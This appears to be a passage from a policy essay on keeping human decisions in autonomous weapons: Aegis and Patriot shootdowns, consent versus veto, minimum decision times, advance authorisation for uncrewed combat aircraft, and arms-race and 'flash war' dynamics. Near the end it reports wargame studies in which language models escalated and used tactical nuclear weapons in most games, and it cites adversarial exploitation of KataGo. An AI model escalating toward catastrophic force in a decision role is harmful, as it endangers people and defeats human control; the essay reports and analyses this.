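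The display made such errors more likely. It did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, sometimes in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, told Ding that he had argued hard for an indicator that would show this. His managers had some reasonable objections, including the limited space on the screen. Ding blames a design process in which the Navy reviewed long written specifications and had little chance to try the system before it was finished.

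The official investigation put more weight on stress. Some psychologists thought the crew had unconsciously fitted the evidence to an attack they already expected, though later researchers have disputed this. Both explanations could be partly true, because expectations have more influence when a display is confusing.

The crew had about four minutes from the airliner's appearance on radar to the decision to fire, at least four times as long as the Patriot crew had with the Tornado. As with the school in Minab, more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check again. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain never got the clear evidence he thought he needed to rule out an attack. A companion report, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S.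 Errors*, quotes Crowe as saying that the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile" even without one crewman's false report of a military identification signal.

That label reversed the burden of proof. No weapon could fire without the captain's order, so formally this was consent. But if a captain assumes that an unknown aircraft is hostile and looks for a reason not to fire, his decision works much like a veto.

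Aegis crews can still make this kind of mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived.

### The shots that people stopped

Judging supervisors only by their disasters would be unfair. When a crew decides not to shoot at an airliner, the plane lands normally and its passengers never learn that anyone considered firing. If supervisors stopped 90 of 100 wrong engagements, the public would hear mostly about the other ten.

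There are hints of such successes. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, an unofficial account, says that the crew of the nearby USS Sides judged the airliner non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. Hawley mentions reports of close calls between Patriots and friendly aircraft in 1991. In 2003 a pilot complained that Patriot radars were regularly locking on to friendly aircraft, yet the batteries shot down only two. Crews may have rejected many of the other targets. The software may also have corrected itself, or locked on without recommending a shot. Without logs of what operators saw and did, nobody can tell how often they prevented a mistaken shot.

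The logs would also have to record mistaken vetoes. Suppose an automatic weapon is about to make 1,000 engagements, 20 against friendly aircraft and the rest against enemy missiles. A supervisor who stops half of the wrong shots and 2 per cent of the right ones saves 10 friendly aircraft but lets about 20 enemy missiles through. This could be a good trade if the missiles are heading for an empty runway or the battery has time to fire again, but it would be a terrible one if they are heading for a crowded ship.

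Research on other kinds of decisions gives some reason for caution. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when they were worse. Few of these tasks resemble missile defence, and an average is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, which a veto mainly exists to prevent. Still, the pattern suggests giving supervisors the decisions they are better at, such as whether an unexpected aircraft might be friendly, and leaving the timing of the intercept to the machine.

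Ramos's mistaken order to fire in Afghanistan is also a warning about those decisions. He gave it after 20 hours of fighting, and he now thinks software that combined his team's reports and flagged contradictions might have helped. His account is weak evidence of what human judgment catches, because leaders who notice something odd and hold fire have no such mistake to report.

### What makes a veto real

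A supervisor needs enough time to complete all four steps. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Five seconds is long enough to press a button but often too short to identify an object. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, probably including Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in most of the situations described here. For these weapons, the real human decision often comes earlier, when someone turns on the automatic mode or limits what it may shoot at.

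Extra time helps little without independent information. Three reports that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time will all be wrong together only once in 1,000 cases if their errors are unrelated, but can all be wrong 10 per cent of the time if they share one mistaken assumption. Several people on the Vincennes may have repeated the same error because they looked up the same track number. The Patriot crew had its own radar and an identification signal that was known to be unreliable. A camera, a flight plan or a call to air traffic control would have been a better check than another look at the same screen.

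Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. If every simulated alarm represents a real missile, crews learn that firing is always correct. The Defense Science Board wanted exercises with confusing scenarios and unannounced surprises. Such training may be harder with newer weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Aegis and Patriot follow written rules, so engineers can trace a mistake afterwards, whereas software that learns from data can fail in ways its designers didn't predict. Crews can still practise holding fire when something doesn't fit, even though they can't rehearse the specific errors that nobody has seen yet.

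Finally, a supervisor needs the authority to refuse a shot, and confidence that commanders will back him if he stops one that turns out to have been right. Patriot operators could abort a missile, but the Army had taught them to trust the system without question. An exercise could test whether a crew has this authority in practice by mixing friendly aircraft in with the incoming missiles without warning. If the crew never stops a wrong shot, humans are effectively out of the loop, even if the manual gives them a supervisory role.

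## Ways to keep a human decision without losing the engagement

A person who has to approve a shot needs time to check it, and taking that time may get people on his own side killed. Whether he should wait anyway depends on how many mistakes the wait prevents, how many losses it causes, and how bad each would be. A commander should require consent when:

fall in probability of a wrongful engagement × its cost > rise in probability of an own loss × its cost

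A wrongful engagement is an attack on something the commander didn't want to hit, such as an airliner or a friendly jet. Suppose that waiting for a pilot's approval cuts wrongful engagements from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent but raises own losses from 5 per cent to 15 per cent. Wrongful engagements fall by 1.5 percentage points and own losses rise by 10, so waiting for approval is worthwhile only if a wrongful engagement is at least 6.7 times as bad as an own loss (10 ÷ 1.5).

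If one's own side could lose an uncrewed jet worth $28 million and the possible mistake is shooting down a full airliner, almost anyone would put the ratio far above 6.7. If the jet is protecting a radar aircraft with a crew of 20, the delay could also kill the crew, which may change the answer. Whatever the ratio, the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

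A commander can also choose how long to wait. In this made-up example, the last three columns give the total cost of 100 engagements, counting each own loss as 1:

| Wait | Wrongful engagements | Own losses | Cost if a wrongful engagement counts as 1 | Counts as 3 | Counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% | 7 | 11 | 25 |
| 5 s | 1.2% | 6% | 7.2 | 9.6 | 18 |
| 10 s | 0.8% | 8% | 8.8 | 10.4 | 16 |
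| 20 s | 0.5% | 15% | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20 |

If a wrongful engagement is judged three times as bad as a loss on one's own side, waiting 5 seconds is better than not waiting, and not waiting is better than waiting 20 seconds. If it is judged ten times as bad, waiting 10 seconds is best. A quick check can therefore be worthwhile even when a full check would take too long.

Commanders rarely know these probabilities. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent takes about 860 engagements with the person and 860 without. US Patriot batteries fought 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Distinguishing a loss rate of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent takes only about 140 of each. An air force will therefore learn about the losses that waiting causes long before it learns about the errors that waiting prevents, which could bias it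 towards speed.

Simulators can provide enough engagements, but the error rates they produce depend on how many airliners, friendly jets and decoys the designers include. Records from real use would help, but only if someone keeps them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three didn't know whether their project would have continuous monitoring once deployed. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that test results may no longer hold for a weapon that keeps learning after it enters service.

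### Advance authorisation

A pilot who can't approve a shot in 3.7 seconds can approve it in advance. He might authorize a CCA to fire, for the next ten minutes, at any aircraft that enters a certain box of airspace from the north, transmits the radar signal of a particular enemy fighter, and doesn't answer an identification request. The CCA can then fight at one mile without further approval, even if the enemy jams its link to the pilot.

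General White may have meant this when he said that CCAs can fire "within pilot-defined parameters". It would be hard to reconcile with the Air Force's promise that CCAs will not employ weapons autonomously, because the aircraft would select the individual target. The Pentagon's directive would probably class such a CCA as an autonomous weapon, since "any enemy fighter in this box" is much broader than a particular flight of aircraft.

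*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a formal version called an advance control directive. Before the mission, a commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would run the machine through many scenarios, slowing down the fast ones so that people could examine each decision and speeding up the slow ones to keep their interest. They would then record which missions the commander authorises and within what limits, what risks he accepts, who is responsible for which functions, and what the machine must record. Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, it should have a document like this behind it, but she doesn't argue that such weapons are justified.

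Devitt took the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to say which treatments they would refuse if they can no longer speak for themselves. She cites a 2020 review by Morrison that found extensive evidence that these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are deep enough to cover what actually happens. Devitt replies that engineers can limit a machine to a few predictable functions, and that the machine, unlike a patient, won't revise the agreement. But patients may change their minds because they have learned something new, and a machine that can't adjust in the same way will follow an order that no longer makes sense.

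Narrow limits reduce this risk. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the others. In November 2026, countries agreed only to spend two years developing an instrument that may or may not be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Limits also have a military drawback, because an enemy who works out what they are can stay just outside them.

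Devitt's proposal is a concept, and she reports no trial of it. An air force could test it by having pilots write authorisations for simulated missions and then asking them whether they would have approved each shot the CCA took.

### Consent to attack, veto in self-defence

Under this arrangement, a CCA needs human approval to attack but may defend itself unless somebody stops it. If it detects a missile 10 kilometres away approaching at 1,000 metres a second, it has ten seconds to respond. It can immediately turn, release decoys and jam the missile's radar. If it carries a weapon that can hit the missile, it can fire that too unless the pilot vetoes the shot. It still needs approval to shoot at the fighter that launched the missile.

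The trade-off rule supports this division. When a missile is seconds away, any delay makes a loss much more likely, and the missile has nobody on board who could be harmed by shooting at it.

The difficulty is that the machine has to recognise an attack, and it gets the least supervision when it classifies something as one. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed they were defending themselves. A loose definition of self-defence would also let the CCA attack almost anything. For example, an enemy fighter that points its radar at the CCA hasn't attacked it yet but could do so within seconds.

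*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers a tighter definition in its proposal for a minimum decision time. The proposal would exempt systems that shoot at munitions already in flight, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds. Engineers could narrow the exemption further by speed. No airliner and hardly any military aircraft can fly at 1,000 metres a second, so a CCA that defended itself automatically only against objects that fast would be very unlikely to hit a friendly jet. However, it would need human approval to fire at slower missiles, including most cruise missiles.

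In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. This mixed record is the closest thing to a test of automated defense. The Patriots were protecting people, but a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) defending only itself would be protecting a machine, so friendly pilots may reasonably object if that puts them at any risk.

### Control that shifts with the time available

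A computer can also estimate how much time is left and adjust the human role to fit. The F-22 pilot in the earlier example needed 21 seconds to notice a request, check the target and approve the shot, so his CCA might use these settings:

- With more than 25 seconds left, it waits for his consent.
- With 8 to 25 seconds left, it fires at the last useful moment unless he stops it.
- With less than 8 seconds left, it fires only within limits he set beforehand, and otherwise tries to escape.

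This keeps consent for most long-range shots and gives it up only when the pilot couldn't have used it. Cowen and Williams propose something similar called variable autonomy. *Losing the Loop* (2026) would also adjust autonomy to the mission, but would require human checkpoints at set points of escalation and logs that investigators can audit. Its authors, Annett and Giordano, want people more involved when the risk is high and machines more independent when time is short. A shot at an unidentified aircraft at close range is both risky and urgent, and their model doesn't settle whether risk or urgency should take priority.

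People can lose track of which setting is on, as a US officer did before a Patriot shot down the Navy jet in 2003. A CCA that changed settings by itself during a fight would make this mistake easier to make. The enemy can also exploit the thresholds by keeping a fighter hidden until 7 seconds before the last useful moment, so that a machine judges it. This gives the enemy an advantage if the fighter carries decoys that fool machines better than pilots.

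Warnings would help with the first problem. Cowen and Williams describe an uncrewed boat that runs its engine harder to hold position while seaweed fouls the propeller. If the boat doesn't report this, the operator learns about the problem only when the engine reaches its limit and the boat suddenly drifts. They want automation to warn people early that it is compensating for something. A CCA could similarly show the pilot a countdown to the next change of setting.

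Cowen and Williams proposed a testbed in which experts would choose between pairs of computer-generated strike plans, but they reported no results. A 2009 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues offers some encouraging evidence for a related idea. Participants supervised simulated air and ground vehicles, with software that identified targets for them only when they started to miss changes on their screens. These participants noticed more changes and felt less overloaded than people who had the software all the time. But the software responded to the person's performance, not to how much time was left, and nobody had to decide whether to fire.

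### Sorting decisions by whether anyone can undo them

An air force could let a CCA take actions that can be reversed, such as turning, and require human consent for those that can't, such as firing a missile that might hit an airliner. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines an F-35 pilot attacking air defences alongside several MQ-28 Ghost Bats. When a new radar appears, the Ghost Bats recommend a change of formation. The pilot lets them choose the detailed manoeuvres but keeps the authority to use lethal force.

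The machine can save time by preparing while the person thinks. In the F-22 example, the CCA needed 3 seconds after approval to get into position and launch. If it got into position during the pilot's 15-second check, it would save most of those 3 seconds, and the pilot would still make the same decision with the same information.

However, an action that is easy to reverse can have lasting effects. The American F-16 pilot who fired at a Patriot battery in 2003 was reacting to its radar. The crew could have switched off the radar at any time, but that wouldn't have recalled his missile. Preparation can also pressure the supervising pilot to approve. If the CCA has already flown within range of the enemy by the time it requests permission, refusing may mean losing the aircraft.

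Designers could use the same principle to create more time by making the launch partly reversible. The missile in the earlier long-range example flew for about 64 seconds. If it self-destructed unless a human approved the strike during flight, the CCA could fire at once and the pilot would have most of a minute to check the target. This would waste missiles and require a link that survives jamming. It would also break the Air Force's current rule on weapon release.

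Visser's scenarios are hypothetical, so they illustrate the arrangement without testing it.

### Screens that show the evidence

Better screens could help a person make more use of the same few seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a naval officer who sees a recommendation to attack a boat, with a confidence score of 94 per cent. She has time to read the score but not to ask what accounts for the other 6 per cent, or whether the radio signal the software matched to the boat came from it.

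The score may also mean less than it seems to, because it measures how well an object fits what the software learned in training, and an enemy can build something that fits. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

A more useful display for the F-22 pilot might show that the target's radar signal matches an enemy fighter, that it hasn't answered an identification request, that the last independent sighting was 12 seconds ago, and that a friendly jet is due in the same area. He could then see that he needs to check whether the target is the friendly jet. Cowen and Williams would go further and make operators criticise the machine's reasoning or work through a what-if scenario before they approve.

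Extra information takes time to read, and some of it makes people hesitate. Devitt cites research by Rydmark and colleagues (2021), which found that telling commanders about uncertainty can delay their decisions, because people dislike ambiguity. Training helped if people practised with uncertain information when they weren't under time pressure.

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. When the AI explained its recommendations, people accepted them more often, whether they were right or wrong. In another 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues forced people to think first, for example by making them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. This reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced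 it most. The participants weren't pilots in combat, but the results suggest that an air force shouldn't choose its displays by asking which ones pilots like.

### A minimum time to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a minimum wait of five seconds between the machine's recommendation and the attack, with longer waits when an action is hard to reverse, many civilians are nearby, or the type of target is ambiguous. Commanders could waive the five-second minimum when they had an operational need.

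The group based its floor on two kinds of research and set it between their results. Studies of drivers who take over from self-driving cars suggest that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of the situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Research on combat identification found that people were significantly worse at identifying targets when the positions on their screens were about ten seconds out of date.

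The driving studies are reasonable evidence that three seconds is too short, but they don't show that five is enough. In one experiment described earlier, drivers understood their situation best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice. The combat research concerns outdated information. An operator looking at a ten-second-old picture is worse off than one who has ten seconds to study a live picture, so the finding is weak evidence about how long people should wait.

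The group also cites the Tornado shootdown. It puts the time at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry put it at a minute, and it admits that a five-second minimum might not have prevented the shootdown.

In air combat, the effect of a five-second minimum delay depends on when the CCA requests approval. If the enemy is still 50 seconds from missile range, the delay does no harm. At one mile, the fighters meet in 3.7 seconds, so the delay rules out every shot the CCA hasn't already requested. The group accepts that the delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that fire at machine speed.

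A minimum time also can't make the operator think about the decision. By his own account, the Israeli officer who worked with Lavender took about four times the proposed minimum over each target and still checked little more than the person's sex. The F-22 pilot needs 5 seconds to notice a request, so the whole period could pass before he has read anything. The rule would work better if the clock started when he acknowledged the request, though a busy pilot might then acknowledge it too late to fire. The rule doesn't require consent either, since a weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless stopped would meet the minimum.

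The group reports no trial of its proposal. An experiment could give pilots 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds with the same mix of friendly and enemy aircraft, and the results could supply real numbers for the table at the start of this section.

### Meaningful human command

Many diplomats and campaigners say people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, which usually means that an operator understands what the weapon is doing and can step in. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace control with command. They credit Devitt with introducing the term but base their version on mission command, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose and limits and leaves subordinates to work out how to carry it out. Under their proposal, the commander would treat a machine in much the same way.

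They argue for the change because constant supervision needs a constant link, which the enemy can jam, and gives up much of the speed that makes an autonomous machine worth having. They also argue that armed forces wouldn't need a new system of accountability, because they already hold commanders responsible for what their subordinates do, even when the commanders don't watch every action.

Official wording in the United States and elsewhere leaves room for this. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, quotes a British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO one for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". As with the American directive, neither phrase requires a person to judge each shot.

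Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a story about an uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to contact him with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when he hears about it partway through, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

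In the story, this is good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But suppose a CCA that may attack only inside a box of airspace has the same freedom. An enemy fighter crosses the edge of the box while the link is down, and the software infers that the commander would want it destroyed. If the software is wrong, the commander's judgment a minute later makes no difference to whoever was in the aircraft. The Pentagon's directive is stricter than the story on this point. Under it, a weapon that can't stay within its intended time and area should break off or request new instructions. A commander can reasonably let a machine stretch the limits on its route, but not the limits on what it may shoot.

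The case that machines can follow a commander's intent is also thin. In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether armed robots could handle shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to yes, two of them with qualifications, based partly on a fictional story they wrote. The vehicle in the story had to weigh travel time against the risk of detection, which software can estimate. Whether an attack would cause too much harm to civilians is much harder to measure.

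Devitt sets a stricter standard, arguing that a commander can be morally responsible only if he chose freely, had the relevant facts and could understand them. A commander who signs an authorisation after seeing only part of the evidence doesn't meet that standard, even if a court could still punish him. Keeping a commander in charge can therefore leave someone to blame even though no one made a real decision about the target.

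### When an approval is out of date

An advance approval is still a judgment about the target if the approver, shown the actual target just before the shot, would recognise it as one he meant to attack, for the reasons he had when he gave the approval. If he approves an attack on four enemy fighters, his approval may still be valid ten minutes later if the radar has tracked them without a break, but it may be invalid after ten seconds if they have mixed with other aircraft and the radar has lost track of which is which.

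When the approval covers an area, its safe life depends on what could enter:

safe life of the approval ≈ distance to the nearest aircraft it must not hit ÷ that aircraft's speed

If the pilot has checked that no friendly or civilian aircraft is within 60 kilometres of the box, one flying at 250 metres a second could still reach it in four minutes, so his check is good for only that long. The ten-minute authorisation described earlier would outlast it by six minutes. The CCA could receive regular updates on other traffic, but if jamming stops them, its permission to fire should expire too.

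Ground targets can also move after the information that justified attacking them was collected. Just Security gives the example of drones sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they were seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres, compared with about 20 after five minutes. The drones would be searching among vehicles that nobody had looked at. If their attack then broke the laws of war, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible.

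A strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may be an example of approval by area. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that a New York Times investigation found that Russian operators directed a drone towards the station and its software then chose what to hit, probably propane tanks. Three civilians died. Homeland Security News Wire adds that the wreckage apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator, which would be consistent with people setting the destination before launch. The investigators worked from wreckage, so they can't be sure what the software was looking for. But if their account is right, people made the worst decision when they chose a petrol station, and a human check of the final target might not have changed anything.

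Sometimes a person nearby can renew an old approval. In another of Visser's scenarios, two F-35 pilots lose contact with headquarters on the way to a target that their commanders chose before take-off. They check their fuel, the threats and the risk to civilians before deciding whether to continue. A CCA on its own can check its fuel, but its sensors and software limit how well it can assess the risk to civilians.

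The table lists the decision windows that suit each proposal. The times are rough and assume a pilot who needs about 20 seconds to check an unfamiliar target.

| Proposal | Decision windows it suits | What the person still decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance authorisation | Under 5 s, or any length if the link may fail | Which types of target, where and until when | The situation changes and the permission doesn't |
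| Consent to attack, veto in self-defence | 20 s or more for attacks; a few seconds for defence | Each attack, and when automatic defence is on | The machine mistakes an aircraft for a missile |
| Control that shifts with time | Windows that vary from seconds to minutes | Each shot when there is time; otherwise the limits | The person loses track of the setting, or the enemy forces a change |
| Sorting by reversibility | About 15 s or more | Each weapon release | A "reversible" step provokes the other side or makes refusal too costly |
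| Screens that show evidence | About 10 s or more | Each shot | The person reads too slowly, or a wrong answer looks more convincing |
| Minimum decision time | Well over 5 s | Whether to approve or stop each shot | The time passes without any real checking |
| Meaningful human command | Any length, if planning starts hours or days before | The purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk | The machine misreads the purpose or oversteps a limit |

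## Whether competition forces people out of the loop

Keeping a human decision can cost a country aircraft that a more automated force would have saved, so the country might give it up if it thought its enemy already had. Kendall's claim that the side with a human in the loop will lose is part of a longer argument about competition:

1. A rival stops requiring a person to approve each shot.
2. Its weapons therefore act sooner.
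3. The side that acts sooner wins.
4. Every other country has to drop human approval too, or lose.

The second step holds only if the person was causing the delay. In the earlier example of an F-22 pilot with one CCA, removing the pilot's 21 seconds would only have made the CCA wait longer for the enemy to come within range.

The third step depends on whether the slower side can still fire. Suppose two fighters have one missile each, each missile has an even chance of hitting, and neither aircraft can dodge. At 80 kilometres, the missile in the earlier example takes 64 seconds to arrive. An opponent who needs 21 seconds longer to get approval still fires before then, so each side has a 50 per cent risk of losing its aircraft, the same as if they had fired together. At one nautical mile, the missile arrives in about 1.5 seconds. An opponent who needs 2 seconds longer can fire only if the first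 missile misses, so the faster side's risk falls to 25 per cent.

Real pilots dodge, and a pilot may have to turn away from an incoming missile before he can shoot, so firing first is worth more at long range than in this model. But the largest gain comes when the extra delay is longer than the missile's flight time, which happens mostly at close range.

The fourth step assumes that removing people is the only answer to a faster enemy. A country could also detect the enemy sooner, buy longer-range missiles or approve some targets in advance. Whether it would want to copy its rival depends on how it values the results. In this made-up example, higher numbers are better for the country that is choosing:

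| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival removes it |
|---|---|---|
| We keep human approval | 3 | 0 |
| We remove it, and speed matters most | 4 | 1 |
| We remove it, and mistakes matter more | 2 | 1 |

If speed matters most, removing human approval is better whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0). Both countries then remove it and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the competition argument assumes. If mistakes matter more, because automatic weapons shoot down friendly jets or start unwanted fights, a country does best by keeping approval as long as its rival does. With these numbers, it should keep approval if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to have kept it. In that case, wrong beliefs about a rival could cause a race that both sides want to avoid.

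Armed forces have already given up human approval in some cases, though rarely because a rival did so first. The US Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 because Iraq's ballistic missiles were fast, and Iraq had not automated anything comparable. Ukraine put terminal guidance on its drones because Russian jamming cut the link to the operator. Missile speed and jamming are both pressures from an enemy, but they would exist even if every country required a person to approve each shot.

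### What China and Russia have said and done

China supports human control in principle but has defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that few would qualify. In a 2018 paper for UN weapons talks, it listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that the weapon can learn to act in ways people don't expect. A Chinese equivalent of the CCA with an off switch would fall outside that definition, even if it chose its own targets. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not cover conventional weapons.

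China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was coming but didn't specify who would approve a shot. China's tests provide more evidence about autonomous flying than about autonomous firing. In 2023, Chinese researchers reported that a small drone flown by onboard AI had beaten one flown by a person on the ground in a real dogfight lasting about 90 seconds. Link delay may have handicapped the human pilot, as it did Thirtyacre's pilots. China also displayed uncrewed combat jets at a military parade in September 2025, but a parade can't show whether they would need human permission to fire.

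Russia has been more open about wanting freedom to act as it chooses. According to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said in September 2026 that human control matters but that each state should decide what form it takes. He added that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In a 2022 paper, Russia wrote that either an operator or a "higher-level" control system should be able to change a weapon's mode or switch it off. That wording could allow one machine to supervise another.

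Russian practice seems to go further than known Chinese practice. In 2023 a Russian deputy prime minister claimed that an S-350 air-defence battery had shot down Ukrainian aircraft in automatic mode with no operator involved. If he was right, Russia did what Patriot crews had done 20 years earlier. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia may also have chosen its own final target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

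American officials have often made stronger claims about rivals than this record supports. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, warned that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, argued in 2021 that Chinese or Russian commitments to a ban would probably be empty. Both claims could be right, but they are predictions. Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco, predicted in 2018 that nobody would fight on future battlefields, but he may also be a poor guide because his company sells the machines that would replace soldiers.

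Neither China nor Russia has published a policy of removing human approval from air combat. The first step of the argument is therefore unproven for fighters, though it is well supported for some air defences and perhaps some Russian attack drones. China's military also has a political reason to hesitate, because the Communist Party insists on tight control over its forces and autonomous machines weaken that control.

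### Objections to the value of speed, and the replies

Speed doesn't help a force that shoots at the wrong target, because the force wastes a missile, gives away its position and may kill its own pilots. A defender of automation can reply that some settings contain few wrong targets. Over an empty ocean in a major war, a rival might accept a higher error rate than the United States would and still come out ahead. This argument is strongest once airliners have stopped flying and each side knows where its own aircraft are, and much weaker in the first hours of a crisis.

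Factors other than targeting software also set the pace of many campaigns. Russia and Ukraine have fought for more than four years, and the supply of shells, drones and soldiers has mattered throughout. Strikes on Iran seem to have slowed after the first day. Politicians also pause wars, refuse targets and limit where aircraft may fly. The counterargument is that speed still matters because campaigns consist of engagements. If an air force loses two aircraft for each one it shoots down because it always fires second, it may run out of aircraft long before it runs out of missiles. This argument is strong for air combat but weak for planned strikes on buildings.

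A fast machine can also be easy to fool if the enemy learns how it reacts. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach an AI sensor undetected. The engineers had trained it on people walking. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, one dressed as a fir tree, and the sensor missed all of them. Machines with superhuman skill can fail in this way too. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit mistakes by KataGo, one of the strongest programs at the board game Go. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat their program.

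A decoy that fools one autonomous aircraft may fool a thousand others running the same software at the same time. Engineers can retrain the software, but only once they discover the trick. People fall for decoys too, but a pilot who does so makes only one mistake. If an air force keeps some human approval, the enemy must also fool human judgment, which requires a different kind of deception.

### Two automated forces and no referee

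On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, mostly within a few minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators traced the crash to a program selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts when the market was already volatile. High-speed trading software began passing the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, the software traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than it had at the start. An automatic rule at the exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

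Scharre fears that automated weapons could produce a "flash war" in the same way, with each side's machines reacting to the other's before anyone can intervene. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) lists this as a concern many observers share. Scharre stresses that a stock exchange can pause trading for everyone, while two countries at war have no referee to pause the fighting. Regulators could also cancel some of the worst trades afterwards.

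Suppose two groups of uncrewed aircraft patrol near each other. Each group carries 20 missiles and has orders to answer every missile with two. A sensor fault then makes one aircraft fire by mistake. If each side reacts within two seconds of detecting a launch, both groups would run out of missiles about ten seconds after the first shot, before anyone in either capital had heard about it.

The comparison with the stock market is limited because share orders travel in milliseconds, while a missile may take 30 seconds to arrive. If the machines waited for a missile to hit before firing back, the same six rounds would take about two and a half minutes, long enough for a nearby commander to stop them. A limit on shots would help even more. If neither side's machines could fire more than four missiles without new permission from a person, the exchange would end after eight missiles. Each country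 can set such a limit by itself without slowing its first shot.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later oversaw the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, examined the wider danger in *When Speed Kills* (2019). He separates two features of these weapons, greater speed and less human control. A country that expects to lose very quickly if attacked may feel pressure to attack first, or to let its machines react without human approval. But leaders also dislike weapons they can't control, and that may hold them back. Horowitz thinks both problems are worse because countries can't easily tell what a rival's software can do. He argues from theory and military history, and had no crisis between two automated forces to study.

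For the RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues ran a wargame about a future East Asian crisis in which autonomous systems were widely used. Players represented the governments and armed forces of the United States, China and other countries. They changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve. The speed of those weapons led to escalation in the game that nobody had intended.

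The signalling result is worrying because a signal works only if the other side notices it. A rival can see a crewed bomber arrive but can't see someone change a setting from consent to automatic. RAND's evidence is thin, though. It comes from one exploratory game, with no matching game using slower machines, and people had to decide how weapons that don't yet exist would behave. The game shows that unintended escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

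Researchers have since used AI models as the players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it had a deadline. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven older models 400 foreign-policy scenarios and found large differences in their recommendations. Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, generally recommended more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

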